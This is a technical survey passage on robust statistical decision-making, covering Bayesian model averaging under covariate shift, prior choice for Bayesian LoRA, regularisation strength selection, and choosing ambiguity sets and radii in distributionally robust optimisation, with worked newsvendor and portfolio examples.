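*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed that accurate Bayesian averaging could make a neural network's predictions much worse when the inputs changed. Researchers had for years regarded Bayesian neural networks as a robust alternative to ordinary training.

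Most Bayesian neural networks rely on rough approximations to the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulation method that samples the posterior far more accurately but took hours on eight processors even for small networks. They averaged the predictions of the sampled networks and compared the result with the single most probable set of weights (the ordinary penalised fit) and with an ensemble of ten such fits. They trained the networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), then tested them on corrupted images and related datasets.

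With ResNet-20, a larger network from an earlier study by Izmailov and others, the Bayesian average classified 44% of the most heavily pixelated photographs correctly and the penalised fit 69%, although the Bayesian average was more than five points ahead on clean photographs. On digits obscured by fog, a Bayesian average with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%. When convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the Bayesian averages were nearly 20 points less accurate than the penalised fit.

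In other tests, Bayesian averages performed well on rotated or shifted digits. On a second set of photographs, they outperformed the single penalised fit but not the ensemble.

The cause is easiest to see in the digits. Their border pixels are always black (zero), so the weights attached to those pixels have no effect on any training prediction, and the posterior for these weights is the same as the prior. The penalised fit sets them to zero because only the penalty acts on them, while each network in the Bayesian average has random values drawn from the prior. If noise brightens the border at test time, the penalised fit's predictions don't change, but the Bayesian networks multiply the noise by their random weights.

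In a linear model, these random effects cancel in the average, so Bayesian linear regression avoids the problem. In a neural network they do not cancel, because each unit typically replaces negative values with zero. If the noisy border adds a random amount with standard deviation 0.5 to a unit that should be at zero, the unit removes only the negative errors, and its average output is 0.20.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear relation. A pixel that is always black is the simplest case. For convolutional networks, the relation must hold within the small patches that the first layer processes. To test this, they added noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This hurt the Bayesian average but not the penalised fit. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected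 both about equally.

More training data from the same source would not help, because the borders would still be black. The result also shows that the translation between priors and penalties has limits. Both fits used the same normal prior, but one took the posterior mode and the other averaged over the posterior, and they behaved very differently under distribution shift.

The proposed remedy is to give the first layer's weights a prior whose covariance is a multiple of the covariance of the training inputs, plus a small constant. Weights along directions in which the inputs never vary then start close to zero and stay there. With this prior, the Bayesian average performed about as well as the ensemble in several tests, especially those with noise or a change of dataset. The average still did worse than the penalised fit on photographs with altered contrast, and the new prior alone helped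 little with convolutional networks on digits.

### Setting priors for larger models

More recent work applies priors to pretrained models. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) addresses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adapt a large model to a new task. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix and adds a product UV of two thin matrices, and training adjusts only U and V.

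If every entry of U and V has an independent normal prior with standard deviation σ, each entry of the product has variance rσ⁴, where r is the rank, the number of columns in U. Going from rank 4 to rank 16 with the same σ therefore makes the variance of every change to the model four times larger. To keep the variance constant, the user has to divide σ by about 1.4.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimate the right scale from the model's errors before adaptation. If the task needs a large update, the errors on related examples should be correlated. Under the prior, the expected product of the errors on two different examples is approximately rσ⁴ times a known measure of how similarly the two predictions respond to a change in the weights. Label noise does not affect this expectation because it is independent between examples. Fitting this relation over all pairs gives the scale in at most 40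 seconds, whereas the adaptation takes 30 to 40 minutes.

The experiments tested the method on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, using four text-classification tasks and between 64 and 4,096 training examples. Measured by negative log-likelihood, a loss that penalises confident mistakes, the method beat the single most probable fit in all 46 runs. Comparing many scales on held-out data gave a slightly lower loss than the method did. The method also did less well at high ranks, where the best scale in the experiments differed from the one the theory predicted.

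Strictly speaking, this prior is not fixed before the data is seen, because the estimate uses the training labels. The experiments also leave the 2021 problem largely unresolved, because they did not test how accurate the model's predictions were on shifted inputs. They tested whether its uncertainty could identify texts from a different task, which it did reasonably well.

### Hedging against a wrong prior

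If users cannot be confident in a prior, they can at least measure how much depends on it. Gotoh and colleagues do this with the two penalties described earlier, one for errors in the posterior for the parameters θ and one for errors in the likelihood. For small phi-divergence balls, dividing each penalty by the square root of its radius gives

posterior sensitivity = √(2/φ″(1)) × SD over θ of E[h | θ],

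likelihood sensitivity = √(2/φ″(1)) × average over θ of SD[h | θ].

Learning removes only the first. But the first can also be small while θ is still very uncertain, if the expected cost hardly depends on θ.

In their pricing example, lowering the price reduces both sensitivities. Demand at price p is normal with mean a + bp and standard deviation 3. The posterior for a has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.75, and the posterior for b has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 2.5. Expected revenue is highest at a price of 5, where it is 12.50. At that price, the formulas give a posterior sensitivity of 88.5 and a likelihood sensitivity of 21.2. Cutting the price to 4 lowers expected revenue only to 12, but reduces the sensitivities to 56.7 and 17.0. Knowing a and b exactly would eliminate the posterior sensitivity but leave the likelihood sensitivity unchanged.

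A phi-divergence ball around the posterior only reweights parameter values that the posterior already allows, so it does not protect against a prior that excludes the true value.

Shapiro and colleagues concentrate on the likelihood. Their Bayesian-DRO method finds the worst-case cost in a Kullback–Leibler ball around the model for each θ, then averages these worst cases over the posterior:

minimise over x: the average, over θ in the posterior, of the maximum, over P in the ball around the model for θ, of E_P[h(x, ξ)].

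They tested it on a newsvendor who loses 8 per missed sale and 3 per unsold unit. They modelled demand as exponential, but true demand followed a normal distribution cut off at zero. The table gives the expected cost of the chosen orders over 200 simulated samples, with the standard deviation of the cost in brackets. The Bayesian-DRO results use the smallest of the three radii they calculated from the data.

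| Method | 5 observations | 20 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | 35.8 (33.5) | 32.2 (28.9) |
| Bayesian-DRO | 36.2 (28.7) | 33.2 (24.5) |
| ERM | 36.8 (32.9) | 32.2 (27.5) |
| Best possible order | 31.0 (25.3) | 31.0 (25.3) |

Bayesian-DRO made costs less variable but did not lower them on average compared with Bayesian averaging. In a portfolio problem with ten observations, its average performance fell further behind, with a return of 0.02 against 0.09 for Bayesian averaging. Shapiro and colleagues call Bayesian-DRO superior in the sense that it offers better combinations of average cost and variance.

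By that standard it beat Kullback–Leibler DRO around the empirical distribution in almost every experiment. They attribute this to the empirical ball, which cannot include any demand missing from the sample. Wasserstein DRO with squared distances did worse when the exponential assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, the ball around the likelihood reduced the effect of the error, but Wasserstein DRO with squared distances, which assumes no model, still did better. With plain distances, Wasserstein DRO gave the same orders as ERM at every radius, as in the shop example.

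Bariletto and Ho keep the Dirichlet process prior but change how the decision-maker averages. They minimise the posterior average of exp(E_P[h]/β), which penalises decisions whose expected cost varies a lot between plausible distributions. Economists call a dislike of such decisions ambiguity aversion, and a smaller β means a stronger aversion.

Suppose that two distributions are equally probable. One decision has an expected cost of 2 under both, and another has expected costs of 1 and 3. An ordinary Bayesian is indifferent between them. The robust method is equivalent to facing an opponent who can reweight the posterior, subject to a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It treats the second decision as if it had a guaranteed cost of 2.43 when β = 1, or 2.05 when β = 10. A very large β gives back the ordinary Bayesian method, and a β close to zero gives a pure worst case.

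In simulated regressions with 100 observations and 90 inputs, only five of which mattered, Bariletto and Ho found that ambiguity aversion made predictions more accurate and less variable than those of the plain Bayesian version. On three real datasets, with training batches of 20 or 30 records, their method matched or beat a lasso-type penalty on average loss, and its results varied 25 to 36% less between batches. The real-data tests did not include the plain Bayesian version, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from ambiguity aversion and how much from the prior.

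β also needs to be chosen carefully, because it has the same units as the cost. In their simulations, Bariletto and Ho multiplied the loss by 0.001 and set β to 1, which is equivalent to a β of 1,000 on the original scale.

### Checking a prior by simulation

One argument for priors is that others can inspect their assumptions. Yao points out that any prior, whatever its purpose, can be interpreted in terms of data. A user can draw parameters from it, simulate observations from those parameters and see whether the observations look plausible, which statisticians call a prior predictive check. A penalty strength or a radius does not by itself imply a distribution of data, so a user cannot simulate from it in the same way.

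In the newsvendor experiment, for example, Shapiro and colleagues gave the rate of the exponential demand distribution a gamma prior with both parameters equal to 1, for computational convenience. Under this prior, the probability that demand exceeds t units is 1/(1 + t), so demand would be below one unit on half of all days and above ten units on only 9%. The true probability of demand above ten units was 59%, and anyone who knew the shop would have rejected the prior. It had a limited effect because it carries roughly the weight of one extra day with a demand of one unit, but it would have mattered a great deal with only one day of records.

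The same kind of check is useful for a posterior. In the pricing example, a posterior for b with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 2.5 implies a 42% probability that raising the price increases demand.

A poor result on the check need not disqualify a prior, because, as Yao notes, a prior designed for robustness may deliberately predict the data less well in exchange for stability. A good result can also mislead. If someone tests a network's prior only on digits with black borders, the weights attached to those borders will appear harmless. The fault shows up only when the simulated images have bright borders, so the tester must already have thought of that shift to detect the fault.

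## Choosing a regulariser and its strength

A penalty requires choosing a form, f, and a strength, λ. The form determines which decisions count as extreme, and the strength determines how much extra training cost to accept in order to avoid them. Searching over values of λ using the data can often find a reasonable strength, but the form depends more on judgement, and a poor choice of form is easy to overlook.

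### The form, and the units it depends on

The ridge penalty, a sum of squares, is 25 for both of the coefficient pairs (3, 4) and (5, 0). The lasso penalty is 7 for the first pair and 5 for the second, so the lasso favours relying on one feature instead of two. The lasso therefore suits problems in which only a few features matter.

The effect of a penalty also depends on the units of the features. Suppose a courier firm predicts delivery times from distances that have a standard deviation of 2 kilometres, and the least-squares slope is 3 minutes per kilometre. Ridge regression multiplies this slope by v/(v + λ), where v is the variance of the feature. With λ = 1 and distances in kilometres, v is 4 and the slope falls to 2.4. In metres, v is 4 million and the least-squares slope is 0.003 minutes per metre, so the same penalty has almost no effect. The firm would have to multiply λ by a million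 to get the same predictions as in kilometres, or by a thousand if it used the lasso.

How heavily λ penalises a coefficient depends on the units of its feature. A new search for λ would correct for this if the model had only one feature, but when several features have different units, a single λ penalises some far more heavily than others just because of their units.

The usual remedy is to rescale every feature first, usually by dividing it by its standard deviation. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, show that this choice affects how much each estimated effect is shrunk, especially for yes/no features. Suppose the features are unrelated, there is no noise, each true effect is 1, and the lasso strength is 0.2. After the standard rescaling, their formula gives an estimated effect of 0.80 for a feature present in half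 the records, 0.54 for one present in 5%, and exactly zero for one present in 1%. Ridge regression would shrink all three by the same proportion. Dividing by the variance instead makes the lasso shrink them equally, but the estimates then vary more between samples.

Tuning the strength does not remove this dependence. Larsson and Wallin set λ by cross-validation under two common rescaling methods. On a chemistry dataset, the five largest coefficients under one method were all zero under the other.

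Users who find it hard to say which coefficients are extreme can instead consider which parts of the data might change, as in the DRO translations. For least squares, however, guarding only against changes in the outputs gives nearly the same fit as using no penalty (Okuno, 2024, *An integrated perspective of robustness in regression*).

### Setting the strength by cross-validation

The training cost cannot be used to choose λ because it is always lowest with no penalty. Cross-validation uses records that the fit has not seen:

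1. Choose a list of candidate strengths.
2. Divide the sample at random into equal parts, or folds, typically five or ten.
3. For each candidate, fit the model on all folds but one and measure the cost on the remaining fold, without the penalty. Do this for every fold and average the results.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest average and refit it on the whole sample.

Suppose again that the shop's cost is the squared difference between order and demand. The owner has four records, 30, 30, 20 and 20, and chooses the order that minimises the average cost plus λ times the squared distance of the order from 20. The order is then (25 + 20λ)/(1 + λ). With so few records, cross-validation can hold out one at a time.

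| λ | Order | Training cost | Cross-validated cost | Expected cost under P0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25.0 | 44.4 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 31.3 | 40.3 | 72.9 |
| 3 | 21.25 | 39.1 | 43.4 | 68.2 |

Cross-validation selects λ = 1, which is much better than no penalty. Setting λ = 3 would have been better still, but four records are too few for cross-validation to detect this.

When many candidates are compared, the lowest cross-validated cost tends to underestimate the true cost, for the same reason that ERM's training cost does. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) cites a sonar classifier, chosen by cross-validation, that had an error of 3% in cross-validation and 25% on test data. The paper's remedy is to favour candidates whose fits change little when the training data change slightly.

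For ridge regression, the strength λ can be calculated instead of searched for. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derive the best λ as the noise variance divided by a weighted average of the squared true coefficients. This formula applies when the penalty is λ times the plain sum of squared coefficients and the training cost is a sum instead of an average. The weights depend on λ, so the algorithm starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until λ settles. It estimates the noise variance and the coefficients from one or two preliminary fits. On simulated data, the result was close to the best possible. But like cross-validation, the method aims for the lowest error on new data from the same distribution as the training data.

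### Why the folds do not reveal a shift

Every fold is a random part of the same sample, so the left-out records follow P0 just as the others do. Using more folds therefore provides no information about the target distribution.

Once the office block next door raises demand by 10 units, the expected costs of the three orders in the table become 91.7, 122.9 and 143.2. The best of the three strengths is now λ = 0, but cross-validation on the old records still selects λ = 1.

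Sometimes the user has inputs from the target distribution but not outputs. For this case, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes importance-weighted cross-validation, a method from Sugiyama and colleagues. The method multiplies the cost of each left-out record by the probability of its input in the target distribution divided by its probability in training. For example, if weekends make up two sevenths of the old records but half of the future days, each weekend record gets a weight of 1.75 and each weekday record a weight of 0.7.

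*SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that imitate physical simulations, uses the same weighting and states that it assumes outputs depend on inputs in the same way in both distributions. That assumption fails for the office block, which raises demand on every kind of day. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) chooses between classifiers when the proportions of the classes change. It selects the candidate with the highest predicted accuracy on a particular unlabelled batch.

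If the training data come from several sources, another option is to leave out one source at a time and validate on it. This imitates a shift, but the shifts between known sources may not resemble the next shift. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested the idea on image classifiers. Each task had 64 candidate settings, which varied the strength of a ridge-type penalty and five other quantities, such as the learning rate. The paper's new rule first kept the 16 settings that did best in ordinary validation. It then scored each by its average accuracy across the left-out sources minus the standard deviation of that accuracy, and chose the setting with the highest score.

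Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets and fixed it before testing it on two others. Over 14 target domains, it beat ordinary validation by 0.097 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better in five domains and worse in nine. The interval is too wide to rule out a modest gain or loss. Six settings also varied together, so the result does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

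### The best ridge strength under shift

In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) study how a shift changes the best λ. Their results depend on φ, the number of features divided by the number of observations, and are exact in the limit as both numbers grow.

A shift in the inputs does not change the best strength if the true coefficients are random, with mean zero and the same variance in every direction. The best strength is then φ divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the expected sum of squared coefficients over the noise variance. With 100 features, 200 observations and a ratio of 2, λ should be 0.25. The formula is equivalent to s²/(n t²), the strength derived from a normal prior. If that prior is correct, the posterior mean gives the best prediction at every input, so it does not matter which inputs become more common.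 Ordinary cross-validation then estimates the right strength for the target as well.

Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026), in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, reach a related conclusion for data in clusters with different inputs. If the true coefficients are random, one well-tuned ridge fit to all the data beats a combination of separately tuned fits.

Patil and colleagues consider such evenly spread coefficients unrealistic. With fixed coefficients, the best strength can be negative, which means rewarding large coefficients instead of penalising them. In the shop example, the old records average 5 units above the reference point of 20, but demand after the office block opens averages 10 above it. The ideal order is then 30, which the owner reaches with λ = −0.5. This doubles the records' deviation from the reference point, whereas a positive λ would shrink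 it.

In their similar example of a changed relationship between inputs and outputs, the coefficients in the target distribution are twice those in training, and the noise is small. The best strength is negative at φ = 0.5, although without a shift it is never negative when there are fewer features than observations.

When only the inputs shift, the best strength can be negative only if there are more features than observations. Many sets of coefficients then fit the training data perfectly, and ridge regression with λ close to zero gives the smallest, so the coefficients are already shrunk. For unrelated features of equal variance and φ = 1.5, the fitted coefficients are on average only two thirds of their true values. A strength of −0.04 raises this to about 74%, but the estimates then vary more between samples.

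The trade is worthwhile if noise is low and the target inputs vary more along the direction of the true coefficients than along a typical direction, because too much shrinkage then increases the error especially sharply. In an example with φ = 1.5, Patil and colleagues find that the best regularisation strength is positive without a shift and negative with one.

They also fitted ridge regressions to predict the value of handwritten digits, using 64 training images and 1,000 features. They removed some digits from the test images to create a shift.

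| Digits removed from the test images | Best λ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3, 4 | 0.00 |
| 2, 3, 4 | −0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.44 |

The last row does not follow the trend, perhaps because removing the 1s made the target inputs less aligned with the true coefficients. So a user who knows only that a shift is large cannot tell whether to raise or lower λ.

Patil and colleagues found these values by measuring the error on the target distribution, and they offer no rule for choosing λ without it. *A Ridge Too Far* (2025) reports that an automatic selector allowed to consider negative strengths recovered much of their advantage when that advantage was large. But a selector that uses only data from P0 will miss an advantage that exists only in the target distribution.

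### Designing the regulariser for an uncertain distribution

Leong, O'Reilly and Soh (2025), in *Optimal Regularization Under Uncertainty*, apply DRO to the form of the penalty. They have in mind problems such as reconstructing a medical image from incomplete measurements, where a good regulariser is small for realistic images and large for others. Their criterion is

minimise over f: the maximum, over Q within Wasserstein distance ε of the data distribution, of E_Q[f(x)].

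Here x is the signal itself, such as an image, and doubling x must double f(x). The set of signals with f(x) ≤ 1 must also have volume 1. Without this second condition, setting f to zero everywhere would minimise the criterion but give a useless regulariser.

If f is chosen without considering the worst case, the best f memorises the data. Suppose the data are four equally likely points in the plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). At these points, the Euclidean norm, rescaled to meet the volume condition, equals 1.77, and the rescaled lasso norm equals 1.41. The volume condition also allows the set where f ≤ 1 to be a thin cross with arms 10 units long and 0.025 wide. In that case f is only 0.1 at each data point, and longer, thinner arms would reduce it towards zero. This regulariser is extremely fragile, because moving the first point from (1, 0) to (1, 0.05) raises f from 0.1 to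 4, while the rescaled lasso norm rises only from 1.41 to 1.48.

Optimising for the worst case rules out these extremes. Leong and colleagues computed solutions for the same four points, measuring distance by angle. At ε = 0.01, the set still has narrow spikes through the data points. The spikes widen as ε grows and the data are trusted less. By about 0.3, the regulariser is close to the Euclidean norm, which ignores the data and treats every direction alike. For the ordinary Wasserstein distance and sufficiently regular shapes, the worst case equals the average of the regulariser f on the data plus ε times f's steepest slope, so minimising it penalises steepness in the regulariser itself.

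Requiring f to be convex also prevents memorisation. For the four points, the best convex regulariser is the lasso norm. In a numerical example, the best convex regulariser changed little when one point moved slightly.

The method is not yet practical. The examples are two-dimensional, exact solutions are known in few cases, and no solver scales to large problems. Leong and colleagues study only Wasserstein sets. The user must still choose ε, and then λ when applying the penalty. The criterion measures how small the penalty is on realistic signals, not how accurate the reconstructions will be.

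### The case for regularisation

A standard penalty is much easier to use. Ridge regression, which Timmermans and Alvarez describe as a staple of statistical machine learning, has a closed-form solution, and the search can reuse a single decomposition of the data matrix for every penalty strength.

Regularisation is especially attractive when the user has a validation set from the target distribution. The user fits each candidate on the training data, measures its cost on the target records and keeps the one with the lowest cost. This requires no theory of the shift, and the search can include negative strengths. Suppose the shop's owner records demands of 20 and 40 on two days after the office block opens. The average cost on those days is 100 for λ = −0.5, 125 for no penalty and 156 for λ = 1, so the owner would choose the negative strength. A few target records may be enough to choose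 the strength because it is a single number, even though they could never determine a thousand coefficients.

Still, changing λ only moves the fit along a single path towards or away from the reference point. If a shift makes one feature more important and another less, every fit on that path may be far from the best one for the target.

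## Choosing an ambiguity set and its radius

DRO requires the user to choose the shape and radius of an ambiguity set, which is the set of distributions considered in the worst case. The shape determines which changes to the data the worst case can include, and the radius determines how large they can be. There are several theoretical formulas for the radius, but most account only for sampling error, and the best-known one gives a radius too large to use directly.

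### Three shapes of set

A phi-divergence ball around the empirical distribution contains only reweightings of the records, so every distribution in it puts all its probability on recorded values. If the shop sold flour by weight, no daily demand would ever recur exactly. P0 would then be a continuous distribution, which gives every single value a probability of zero. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that a Kullback–Leibler ball contains such a P0 with probability zero, whatever its radius. This problem does not arise if demand can take only a few known values and all of them have already occurred.

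The ball can be useful even if it doesn't contain P0. For a small radius e, the worst case is roughly the mean cost plus √(2e/φ″(1)) standard deviations. If e = φ″(1)q²/(2n), this is the mean plus q standard errors. Choosing q = 1.645 then gives the usual 95% upper limit on the expected cost of a fixed decision. With Kullback–Leibler divergence and 100 records, this means e = 0.0135. According to Li and colleagues, Lam showed in 2019 that suitably sized divergence balls recover classical large-sample guarantees.

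A Wasserstein ball includes distributions that put probability on outcomes between and beyond the records, so it can contain a continuous P0. To define the ball, the user has to choose a distance between any two outcomes. This is easy for one product counted in units but harder if each record also includes the weather, because someone must decide how many units of demand are equivalent to a change from sun to rain.

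Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* that the usual distance may also have little to do with cost. Suppose a shop sells two products, and demand is 10 for both on half of all days and 30 for both on the other half. In a second distribution, demand is always 10 for one product and 30 for the other, and each product has the higher demand on half of all days. The Wasserstein distance between these distributions is 20. Yet if the shop's total cost is the sum of the costs for each product, every pair of order quantities has the same expected cost under both.

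Moment sets constrain only averages, variances and similar summaries, as in Scarf's newsvendor problem. With unlimited records, the original shop's owner would know that demand has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8.16. Among all distributions with these two values, the worst for an order of 20 has demand of 11.84 or 28.16 with equal probability, which costs 8.16 on average. The true expected cost is 6.67, and more data would not reduce the difference. A moment set is therefore most useful to someone with a reliable mean and variance but few individual records. Ease of computation is now a weaker reason to choose one, because Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that Wasserstein DRO, which had a reputation for being harder to compute, reduces to an ordinary convex optimisation problem for many common costs.

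### A radius large enough to contain P0

The traditional way to set a Wasserstein radius is to make the ball contain P0 with a chosen probability. Whenever it does, the DRO cost estimate is at least the true cost of the chosen decision, because P0 is one of the distributions over which the maximum is taken. In the shop example, a ball of radius 5 contains P0 for six of the nine equally likely pairs of days, and a ball of radius 10 contains it for all nine.

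A real owner cannot do this calculation without knowing P0. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a concentration bound instead, which limits how far the empirical distribution is likely to be from the true one. For large enough n, the ball contains P0 with probability at least 1 − η if its radius is

ε = (log(c₁/η) / (c₂ n))^(1/max(d, 2)),

where d is the number of quantities in each outcome, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on d and on how quickly the tails of P0 fall away. (When d is exactly 2, the formula is slightly more complicated.) The bound assumes that the average of exp(‖ξ‖ᵃ) is finite for some a greater than 1. A normal distribution meets this condition, but an exponential distribution does not.

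Halving the radius takes four times as many records with one product and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many with ten. A shop with ten products and 100 days of records would therefore need 102,400 days, or about 280 years. This happens because data become sparse in many dimensions. Halving the gaps between evenly spaced points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many in a plane and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

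Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves advise against using this radius in practice. The ball is larger than necessary, and the formula uses the number of records but not their values. The cost estimate can also equal or exceed the true cost when the ball does not contain P0. With a radius of 4, for example, the shop's ball contains P0 for only two of the nine pairs of days, but the estimate is at least the true cost of the order for six of the pairs.

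### A radius large enough for the decision

Blanchet and colleagues, who derived the square-root lasso from DRO, set a weaker requirement. As Li and colleagues describe it, the ball must contain a distribution with the same optimal decision as P0, but not necessarily P0 itself. Statisticians call this profile-based inference, and it leads to a radius of order 1/√n.

For example, if the shop's cost is the squared difference between order and demand, the ideal order is the mean demand. The nearest distribution with the true mean is the empirical one with every record shifted by the error in the sample mean. The distance to it is the size of that error, which is below 1.96 standard errors about 95% of the time. With 100 days of records, this gives a radius of 1.96 × 8.16/√100 = 1.6 units. With ten products, the distance is the length of the vector of ten errors, and it still shrinks as 1/√n,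 so four times as much data halves it.

In exchange, the guarantee is narrower. It covers the optimal decision but not the cost estimate, and it relies on large-sample approximations. But for linear models, according to Li and colleagues, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved that a radius of order 1/√n also gives guarantees in finite samples.

### Setting the radius from the data

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap. Cross-validation works as it does for a penalty strength, except that the candidates are radii.

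For the shop, this procedure cannot choose at all. If demand has no upper limit, every radius leads to the same order and so to the same cost on the held-out days. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this property may explain why ERM does surprisingly well in newsvendor problems. An owner who wants DRO for a cautious budget needs a different criterion, and the bootstrap can supply one:

1. Draw n records at random from the sample, with replacement, and solve the DRO problem on them for each candidate radius.
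2. Compare each cost estimate with the average cost of the decision on the records left out of the draw.
3. Repeat many times and keep the smallest radius whose estimate was high enough in, say, 90% of the draws.

Cross-validation is used to find a radius that gives a good decision, and the bootstrap procedure to find one that gives a reliable forecast, so they may well lead to different radii for the same data. Both rely on the assumption that future outcomes will resemble the sample.

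Simulation can also set the radius, as *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) does for sets with several radii. The procedure draws artificial samples from a range of candidate distributions and averages the discrepancies between each sample and its source to get the ratios between the radii. It then calculates how much to scale up all the radii so that the set contains the source. The result depends on whether any candidate resembles P0.

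The ball can be centred on a model's prediction instead of the empirical distribution. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, uses one model to predict the centre and a second to predict the radius, then adjusts the predicted radii using held-out cases so that the ball contains P0 with the desired frequency. This adjustment is a form of conformal prediction and requires the held-out cases to be interchangeable with the new one. Guo warns that randomly splitting a financial time series would break this condition and let information leak from the future into the past.

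In experiments on newsvendor and portfolio problems, Guo found that the calibrated sets could be more reliable, but they did not consistently have smaller radii or lead to better decisions. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) suggests using conformal prediction only to estimate the rough scale of the radius. Conformal prediction controls a single quantile of the outcomes, so it cannot certify that the ball contains P0.

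### A radius for distribution shift

All these radii should shrink towards zero as n grows, because they measure how far a sample differs from the distribution it was drawn from. They protect against overfitting but not against a lasting shift, such as the one caused by the office block next door, which moves the distribution of demand by a Wasserstein distance of 10.

Protection against shift therefore needs a radius that stays large however much data the user collects. The user cannot estimate this radius from the training sample alone and must know something about the shift. Li and colleagues report that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible. An owner with several years of records could measure how far demand has moved from one year to the next, although part of that distance would be sampling error and the next change might be larger.

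Knowing the size of the shift may not be enough to improve the order. Suppose the owner has unlimited old records and correctly sets the radius to 10. The ball now contains the new distribution, and the cost estimate rises from 6.67 to 16.67. But DRO still orders 20 units, at an actual cost of 10, because the ball also contains equally large shifts in every other direction. Now suppose the owner knows that demand will rise by the same amount every day, somewhere between 0 and 10 units. The order that minimises the worst-case cost over this much smaller set is 25, which costs 8.33 whether demand rises by 10 or not at all. Compared with ordering 20, the owner saves 1.67 in the first case and loses 1.67 in the second.

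In the settings that Li and colleagues analyse, DRO has the advantage when the user knows the size of a shift but not its direction, while a related method, robust satisficing, can do better when the user knows the direction but badly underestimates the size.

### The charge of conservatism

Critics of DRO complain that it prepares for events that will hardly ever happen. Tsang and Shehadeh, in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, trace this complaint to the worst-case distribution, which for many common ambiguity sets puts all its probability on a few points even when the true distribution is continuous. In the shop example, the worst case for the moment set has only two levels of demand.

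An ambiguity set can make the cost estimate more conservative without changing the decision. The shop's Wasserstein ball raises the budget but not the order, so an owner who ignores the budget loses nothing. In other problems the set also changes the decision, and the direction of the change depends on the alternatives available. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider an investor who must put all capital into a given list of assets. For natural choices of the set, the DRO portfolio approaches an equal split between the assets as the radius grows. If the investor may also hold cash and faces a strict limit on risk, too large a set can lead the investor not to invest at all.

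Several proposed remedies still optimise against the worst case but exclude implausible distributions from the set, for instance by restricting it to a parametric family or by modifying the Wasserstein distance. Tsang and Shehadeh note that such changes often require a new solution method for each problem. Other researchers question whether the set needs to contain P0.

### Gupta's smaller sets

Gupta, in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argues that the usual sets are too large because they protect against errors in every direction at once. Suppose the uncertainty about P0 consists of 20 independent normal errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. A ball around zero needs a radius of 5.33 to contain all 20 with 90% probability. But the expected cost of any one decision depends only on a weighted sum of the errors. If the squared weights add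 up to 1, this sum exceeds 1.28 only 10% of the time, so a ball of radius 1.28 is enough to protect any decision considered on its own with 90% probability.

Gupta turns this into a method by placing a prior on the parameters of P0. The set must be large enough that, given the data, any decision that satisfies a constraint throughout the set also satisfies it under P0 with posterior probability at least 1 − η. With a list of possible outcomes whose probabilities are unknown, one such set is a Kullback–Leibler ball around the posterior mean with radius

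log(1/η) / (total weight of the prior and the data).

With 20 possible outcomes, 100 records, η = 0.1 and a uniform prior equivalent to one imaginary record per outcome, the radius of Gupta's set is 2.30/120 = 0.019, whereas the standard formula for a confidence region gives 0.136. In large samples, Gupta's set is at most 1.67 times as wide as the smallest possible convex set with the same guarantee, regardless of the number of outcomes. The standard sets are 1.95 times as wide as that smallest set for three outcomes and 4.16 times as wide for 20, and the ratio grows with the square root of the number of outcomes.

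These results require P0 to have a finite number of unknown parameters and the constraint to be concave in them. Expected costs meet the concavity requirement because they are linear in the probabilities. Gupta proves that, for one convex constraint, no set can keep the size advantage. The comparison also assumes a large sample, and with fewer than 20 records the ranking of the sets can change.

The Bayesian guarantee applies to the chosen decision because it treats the data as fixed. A repeated-sample guarantee instead fixes P0 and lets the data vary. Fang and colleagues explain that such a guarantee may fail for the chosen decision even if it holds for each fixed decision, because the chosen decision depends on the same sample as the ambiguity set. Gupta shows that the smaller sets regain the repeated-sample guarantee as n grows if the true problem has a single best solution and other conditions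 hold.

Gupta tested the sets on monthly returns of 12 US industry portfolios from March 1998 to December 2014. Each month, the investor used the previous 36 months of data to maximise the expected return, subject to a limit of 6% on the average loss in the worst tenth of months. The table gives the results over the whole period.

| Method | Average monthly return (%) | Average loss in the worst tenth of months (%) |
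|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.52 | 8.72 |
| Equal split, scaled down to meet the limit on past data | 0.59 | 7.94 |
| Gupta's Kullback–Leibler set | 0.41 | 5.95 |
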